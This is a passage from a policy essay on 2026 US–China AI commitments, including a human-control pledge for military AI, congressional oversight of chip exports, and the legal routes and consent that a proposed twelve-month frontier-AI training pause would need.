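Trump's account was also vague. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "we didn't get into the definition," according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). By 28 November, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, according to the headline of Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

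Bessent may have had a document in mind when he said "when it says that both sides agree", or he may have been speaking loosely. If a text exists, neither government has released it. They could have written one, since the American, Russian and Chinese leaders issued a statement in Shenzhen on nuclear risks. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed, in wording both governments published, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

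The public knows that an American official has described a pledge, but not what the pledge is. If Trump made it, he authorized it alone, and Congress had no chance to consider it beforehand. The 1961 rule on arms limits probably does not apply, because this seems to be a nonbinding promise about how to use weapons. A later president could drop the pledge without notice. Until then, American commanders would have to follow it, and it would affect which weapons the Pentagon buys. If China ignored it, American troops and civilians would bear the risk.

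### Whether Congress has to be told

The September commitments appear important enough that the State Department must report them under the Case Act, because a dialogue and an emergency line between the two leading AI powers could well have a significant effect on foreign policy. If the department disagreed, the senior Democrat on either foreign affairs committee could make a written request for the text. The wording of the two press statements matches so closely that the department would have a poor answer if it said that separate statements are not an instrument.

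The military pledge is harder to classify because the act exempts nonbinding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department or the armed forces. The exemption depends on the authority under which a promise is made, not its subject. Trump made this promise to Xi, and the Treasury secretary announced it, so it seems to rest on Trump's own power to conduct diplomacy. The State Department has cited that same power for the nonbinding instruments it has reported, so it could hardly claim that this promise alone was made under the Pentagon's authority. Government lawyers might still argue that the exemption applies because the armed forces would have to carry out the promise.

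A more basic problem is that there may be no text to send, because the act does not require officials to write down a nonbinding promise. It also contains nothing like Ponsonby's pledge to disclose unwritten ones. A senior member of a foreign affairs committee could still ask for the text, and Congress would at least learn from the department's answer whether one existed.

The presidents' spoken pledge may fall outside the act's reporting rule, and putting it in writing might not change that. If the two militaries turned it into a memorandum, its meaning would be clearer, but the exemption would probably apply. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentioned another such document in September, a memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries agreed to conclude "as soon as possible," and the exemption would probably apply to it too.

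None of the public accounts of the three summits mentions a report to Congress. Officials may have briefed some members in private, but that would not let the rest of Congress or the public judge the commitments.

### Congress and the chips

Congress has been active on China but has had little control over the summits. Zhang and Kim (2026), in *A Congress Reacting to an Executive-Led U.S.-China Relationship*, counted 67 China-related bills between January and June 2026, 15 of them about technology. Few made much progress. They argue that Congress used to set the direction of China policy by proposing restrictions before the executive was ready for them, but now mostly reacts to Trump. They attribute the change partly to Republican control of both houses.

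Their best example is Taiwan. Members of Congress introduced ten bills about it in the first five months of the year and none in June. Six of the ten came in March and April, as Trump prepared to visit Beijing. Members seem to have feared that he would weaken American support for Taiwan in return for better relations with China, and used the bills to warn him against it.

The study appeared in August, before the two later summits, and does not discuss the AI dialogue. Its counts can't show whether members objected to talking to China about AI or were content to let Trump do it. Members want different things from AI policy, and some senators have called for a pause on the most advanced systems.

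The AI OVERWATCH Act is a more direct attempt to control what a president can offer China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January by 42 votes to 2. Khawam (2026) explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that the bill responds to Trump's December 2025 decision to let China buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip. Before licensing such a sale, the Commerce Department would have to give the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee 30 days' notice, or 60 during the summer recess. Congress could then block the sale by joint resolution. For more powerful chips, the department would have to refuse every license.

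The bill matters to the AI commitments, though it does not cover them, because the same officials negotiate AI and trade. A president could relax chip controls to win a promise on AI safety, or offer a safety dialogue to make a trade deal easier to reach. Trump has both loosened and tightened chip controls without a vote. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened them again.

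David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, endorsed a social media post that called the bill an assault on presidential authority. Khawam has the better legal argument. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and presidents control exports only because Congress has passed statutes that let them.

The notice rule would be a weak check, however, because the president could veto a resolution of disapproval, as he can under the Iran review act. The bill copies a law on arms sales under which members have introduced about 300 such resolutions since 1976, and none has stopped a sale. Members have more influence before the formal notice, when the State Department shows planned sales to the committees in confidence and generally waits if a chair or senior minority member objects. But this is a custom, so the Commerce Department might not adopt it even if the bill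 became law.

The ban on more powerful chips would do much more because it would set a limit in advance, as the war clause in the Act of Settlement did. A president who wanted to sell those chips would have to persuade Congress to change the law. The bill does not appear to have become law.

### What a commander in chief can promise

Trump's defenders can say that all three commitments are modest and easy to reverse. The president commands the armed forces and could already order them to keep a human in charge of every major operation. Telling Xi about such an order does not tax or coerce anyone. Two nuclear powers racing to develop AI also have an obvious interest in talking about accidents, and a debate in Congress could turn a cautious first step into a contest over who is toughest on China.

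This defense is convincing for the dialogue and the channel, because anyone can read roughly what the governments promised, and the promises require little of them. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs in September but said some experts still valued the new working groups as a way to keep problems from escalating.

The defense is weaker for the military pledge, because nobody outside the two governments can tell whether it covers only the launching of major operations, which would make it modest, or every decision in which a weapon uses AI. Since there is no published text, a president could also reverse the pledge in secret while voters still believed it held. Bush could not easily have done that with his 1991 arms cuts, because he had told the country which weapons he was removing.

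Nobody can enforce an unwritten promise, but nobody could enforce Bush's written one either, and it still did a lot of good. This promise would be harder to verify, because satellites can't show whether a person approves a strike, and a military could remove that step with a software update. Verification matters less if Trump would keep humans in charge whatever China did, for the same reason that inspectors were not essential in 1991. But if he is counting on China to do the same, Americans are relying on a promise that China has not publicly acknowledged.

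The objection about scrutiny is much stronger than the one about enforcement. A vague understanding can create expectations that later officials feel bound to honor, as Grey's did in 1914, and Congress would not know what those expectations were. Congress decides which autonomous weapons to fund, and it cannot do so sensibly without knowing whether the president has promised not to use some of them.

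Trump could fix much of this without China's agreement by publishing an order to American forces that states which actions require a human decision. The order would not have to reveal how any weapon works. Congress could then write the rule into law, change it or reject it. A joint text would be better still because it would show whether Xi had made the same promise. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

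## A proposed US–China pause on frontier AI, and the consent it would need

On 23 September 2026, the day before the Trump–Xi summit in Washington, 17 Democratic senators asked Trump for a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models. They also asked him to consider a mutual pause in developing them. These requests went much further than the dialogue and emergency channel that the summit produced. A pause would make private companies stop lawful work in which they have invested heavily, so it would need much firmer consent than a promise to talk.

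### What the senators asked for

Senator Chris Van Hollen led the letter. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), he and his colleagues wanted the US and China to discuss oversight of AI models, human control over autonomous systems, and technical ways to check compliance. They cited nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union as evidence that rivals can negotiate verification.

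In IANS's account, the senators wanted Congress to keep working on safeguards at home while the governments negotiated. Neither that account nor the excerpts in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* mentions a vote on the agreement itself. This is surprising because the senators invoked Soviet arms control, and Congress voted on both arms agreements that Nixon signed in 1972. They may have assumed that any formal agreement would come to them for a vote. It might not, because the 1961 rule on arms limits covers armed forces and armaments, not training runs at private companies.

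Senators have objected to being left out when the terms favored China. In a letter released by Senator Warner's office (July 2025), a group of them complained that the administration was giving adversaries sensitive technology in trade talks "without consultation or input from Congress." The complaint about consultation would also apply to a deal that restrained American technology.

A pause also had less support than other forms of cooperation. The co-chairs and AI working group of the bipartisan House Problem Solvers Caucus (2026) asked Trump to coordinate with China on testing and incident reporting. Trump had just rejected limits on AI development in a speech at the United Nations, as ENIKOS's *17 Δημοκρατικοί γερουσιαστές πιέζουν τον Τραμπ για συμφωνία-ορόσημο με τον Σι* (2026) reported.

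### Twelve months under a draft agreement

The senators did not define a pause, but researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, have drafted an agreement that does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and cap further training of existing models at 10²³. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a declared facility that inspectors could visit.

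These limits are strict. The researchers count between 50 and 100 models that had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, finds that such proposals generally set lower thresholds than legislation does. Companies could still sell access to their existing models.

Scher and colleagues want a halt that might last decades. If Trump and Xi instead adopted the same training limits and inspections for twelve months, small hidden clusters would matter little. By the researchers' estimate, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations, so they would need almost two years to reach the banned amount of computation.

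A short pause could also leave out the draft's ban on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After one year, a training run at the limit might produce a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ operations at the start. After ten years, the reduction would be about 59,000-fold, making the limit largely ineffective. Progress may be faster now that AI does some of the research, but dropping the research ban for a year would avoid a difficult fight over free speech.

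The inspections would be harder to fit into a year. Governments would have 120 days to list and consolidate their chips, so a third of the pause could pass before inspectors knew where to look. The two sides could start counting chips earlier, but that would warn companies that a pause was coming.

American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in writing, at the facility, after the developer had disclosed its code and data. A Chinese official could therefore stop an American company from doing something its own government allowed. Under a 1987 treaty, Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a privately owned rocket plant in Utah, but they could not stop the plant from making rockets the treaty permitted. The Senate had also approved their presence.

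### What a president could enforce

Existing statutes would help a president monitor a pause more than impose one. In October 2023 Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but he could issue a similar one as long as Congress keeps renewing the act. The act also lets a president allocate materials and facilities for national defense. Government lawyers might argue that this covers computing power, though ordering companies to leave chips idle would require a very broad reading of the law.

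Scher and colleagues suggest using export controls, which already treat showing certain technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. This would disrupt companies that employ many foreign researchers, but those companies could still train models in the United States with American staff. The main emergency economic law covers transactions in which foreigners have an interest, so it may not cover an American company training a model on its own chips.

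Courts might reject a ban assembled from these powers. In 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court held that he needed authority from Congress to do so.

Congress would therefore have to enact the ban, set criminal penalties for breaking it, fund inspectors, and decide what happens when a company refuses to let them in. The Chemical Weapons Convention raised the same problem. The Senate approved that treaty in April 1997, but Congress took until October 1998 to pass the law that lets the government seek a warrant when a company turns inspectors away. A delay that long would outlast a twelve-month pause.

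Companies might also demand compensation, since the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. A short pause may not require payment, because the Supreme Court held in 2002 that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Moving companies' chips into government-approved facilities would be harder to defend without payment.

| Route | Whom it binds | Enforcement in the United States | How it can end early |
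|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary understanding with companies | The companies that join, morally | Publicity and government pressure | Any company can leave |
| Sole executive agreement | The United States, under international law | Only what existing statutes allow | The president withdraws under its terms |
| Act of Congress carrying out an agreement | Everyone the act covers | Fines, prosecutions and inspections | Congress repeals the act, or the president uses an exit clause |

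The White House has already sought voluntary commitments from AI companies for other purposes. In late September AI leaders signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence," which Trump called "morally binding," according to *Newsweek Maps Congress on AI* (2026). A voluntary pause could begin within days, but a company that suspected a rival of cheating would have a strong reason to resume, and new companies would not have agreed to the pause. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups objected that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to." Competitors who agree to stop making better products also risk an antitrust suit unless the government shields them.

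Voluntary arrangements can also hide coercion, because a company that depends on the government for contracts and export licenses may not feel free to refuse. Even companies that agree willingly cannot consent on behalf of voters. Fortune (2026) reports that the White House met AI companies in August to discuss a finished voluntary framework for testing models. The same day, Senator Warner's office (2026) released a letter in which senators asked for a public framework made with Congress.

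A sole executive agreement would oblige the United States to stop the training runs without necessarily giving the president the power to stop them. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that George W. Bush could not order Texas courts to carry out a treaty obligation that Congress had not made part of domestic law. If an American company ignored the pause and won in court, the United States could be in breach even if the president wanted to comply.

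A twelve-month pause that began in early 2027 would end about a year before the next president took office in January 2029, so that president would not need to end it. But they could not reverse side effects such as what Chinese inspectors had learned or the customers a company had lost.

### The case for acting first

The need for speed is a stronger reason for a president to act alone on a pause than on most agreements, because open debate could defeat the pause's purpose. If companies knew that Congress would vote in two months on a ban, they might start their largest training runs immediately. Announcing the pause without warning would prevent that rush. But the need for speed would not justify going the whole year without a vote, since the companies would already have stopped by the time Congress debated whether to continue.

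Secrecy is a weaker argument for bypassing the legislature. Officials may need to hide how inspectors detect cheating or which tests revealed that a model was dangerous. But companies cannot obey a limit they have not seen, so the limit itself must be public, and legislators could vote on it.

Defenders of executive action can also point out that Congress had stalled. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in September, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until Congress passed safeguards. *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead* (Oliphant, 2026) suggested that the average member of Congress probably had little idea what was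 going on in AI.

Congress's inaction on these bills does not show how it would treat a pause that a president had negotiated and wanted approved, because Trump was arguing against limits at the time. Members have also called for stronger measures since then. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three House and Senate proposals that would create a regulator with power to block dangerous models. In an interview, Senator Elissa Slotkin called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*).

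The most important argument for a pause is that some harm cannot be undone. Scher and colleagues want to halt AI development before anyone trains a dangerous system, because once one exists, governments would also have to control how people run it, which would be more intrusive. They consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable. If they are right about the danger, failing to pause when necessary could lead to extinction, a far greater harm than losing a year of progress to an unnecessary pause.

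This argument supports a pause more clearly than it supports avoiding a vote. It justifies acting before Congress votes only if a catastrophe might happen in the weeks or months a vote would take. Locke's ruler could pull down a house to stop a fire that the neighbors could see, but voters would mostly have to take a president's word that the next model was too dangerous to train. Experts disagree widely about the risk.

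### Costs at home and cheating abroad

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would delay beneficial uses of AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaking sensitive information and give up America's lead. A one-year version would do less harm, but the harm would be uneven. Companies with the best existing models could keep selling them, while their challengers could not catch up. Data center owners might lose customers, and workers who build the centers might lose jobs. A legislature is the obvious place for these groups to argue over who should bear the losses.

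China would not face the same delays. Xi can order Chinese companies to stop, and the national legislature approves what the Communist Party's leaders put before it. This is a weak reason to give an American president equal freedom, because Xi could also let the companies resume without telling anyone. A required vote might even help American negotiators insist on thorough inspections. Lord Kerr made a similar argument about British negotiators.

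A more serious concern is that the law-abiding side will comply alone. The Soviet Union joined the convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and then secretly expanded its program, while the United States had destroyed its stocks. A pause with inspectors would be safer, but American violations would still be easier to discover, because Chinese employees take a much larger risk than American employees when they talk to reporters. Semafor found that even people who saw value in an AI channel with China were wary of trusting it.

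Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If that is still roughly right, a Chinese developer that ignored a twelve-month pause could lead for the second half of it. The largest data centers are hard to hide, so complete evasion seems unlikely, but a president would be relying heavily on inspectors who had barely started work.

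A vote in Congress would let members set conditions for continuing the pause, though it would not stop China from cheating. For example, they could require the pause to end unless the president certified every 60 days that inspectors had the access China had promised.

### How long danger excuses a missing vote

Danger seems to justify a temporary pause better than a lasting ban. If the president turns out to be wrong, companies can resume development, and events during the pause may show whether the fear was reasonable. A lasting ban would also give officials more time to abuse their powers over companies and researchers.

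However, the danger may not be temporary. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year halt might be too short to learn how to control superintelligent AI. They think a one-year halt would mostly delay the problem, and that companies might spend the year accumulating chips for larger training runs. Someone who accepts a pause because AI could be catastrophic therefore has reason to want a long one.

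But the evidence might justify a ten-year pause without justifying the president in imposing it alone for more than a few months. Once members of Congress have had time to examine the evidence and vote, the emergency is no longer a reason to go without a vote.

Temporary powers also tend to last. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than 45 years later. A twelve-month pause that the president could extend by giving notice could continue indefinitely. Each extension should require a vote in Congress and a stronger case than the last, because Congress would have had another year to legislate.

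### Designs for partial consent

Congress could authorize a pause before Trump negotiated one. It could pass a law letting him agree with China to limit training for up to twelve months, provided that the threshold was no lower than the law specified and inspectors had equal access in both countries. The same law could include penalties and compensation. Trump could then act at once with full legal authority, and companies would know the strictest terms they might face. However, members would be voting on a forecast of the agreement, and China would learn how far American negotiators could go. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe are not enough by themselves, because power to block a dangerous model does not necessarily include power to stop all training above a limit.

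A waiting period would give members of Congress the finished text before it took effect. Agreements to share civilian nuclear technology already work this way. Most take effect after 90 days of congressional session unless Congress passes a law against them, but those without the standard safeguards need a vote of approval. Congress approved a civilian nuclear agreement with China in 1985 but attached conditions, and no president certified that China had met them until 1998. With an AI pause, companies would again rush to start training before it took effect, so they would have to stop during the waiting period too. If Congress could only disapprove the pause, the president could veto its disapproval, as the Iran review law allows.

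Closed briefings would address the need for secrecy. Slotkin has proposed a joint committee on AI safety modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep that committee "fully and currently informed," and its members could act on what they learned by drafting legislation. A similar committee could question intelligence officials about Chinese compliance. But it would still be a small group judging for everyone else, and the atomic committee became so close to the industry it oversaw that critics called it a promoter of nuclear power. Congress abolished the atomic committee in 1977.

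A pause could also expire after, say, 90 days unless both houses approved it. The president would then need a majority to continue it, and a veto would not help, which reverses the burden in the Iran law. Trump could write such a term into the agreement himself, but only Congress could guarantee a prompt vote that a Senate minority could not block. Scher and colleagues propose a similar rule for emergencies, in which the head of their technical body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the American and Chinese governments approved it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that Miotti and Wasil (earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, 2023) propose that governments review the threshold at least once a year. Both designs leave reconsideration to governments, whereas a domestic expiry rule would involve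 legislators.

An early expiry date might lead China to hold back until Congress voted, because Xi would have little reason to reveal where China's chips were for a pause that might end in three months. The two governments could begin with inspections at the largest known data centers and exchange full lists only after Congress approved the pause. Presidents can also find ways around a deadline. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires a president to end unauthorized fighting within 60 days, but in 2011 Barack Obama continued air operations over Libya past that point by arguing that they did not count as "hostilities." The pause should therefore depend on penalties that lapse automatically, so that companies could resume without waiting for the president to acknowledge that the deadline had passed.

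The last possibility is for the president to act first and promise a vote later. Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks on 6 March 1933, relying on a doubtful reading of a law from the First World War, and Congress approved the closure three days later. He had good reason not to announce it in advance, since depositors would have rushed to withdraw their money. A sudden pause on AI training could follow the same course. But a promised vote can be delayed, and the longer the delay, the more members of Congress will feel that rejecting the pause would break America's word to China. It is safer to have the pause expire on a set date unless Congress approves it, because companies could then resume training if the vote never came.
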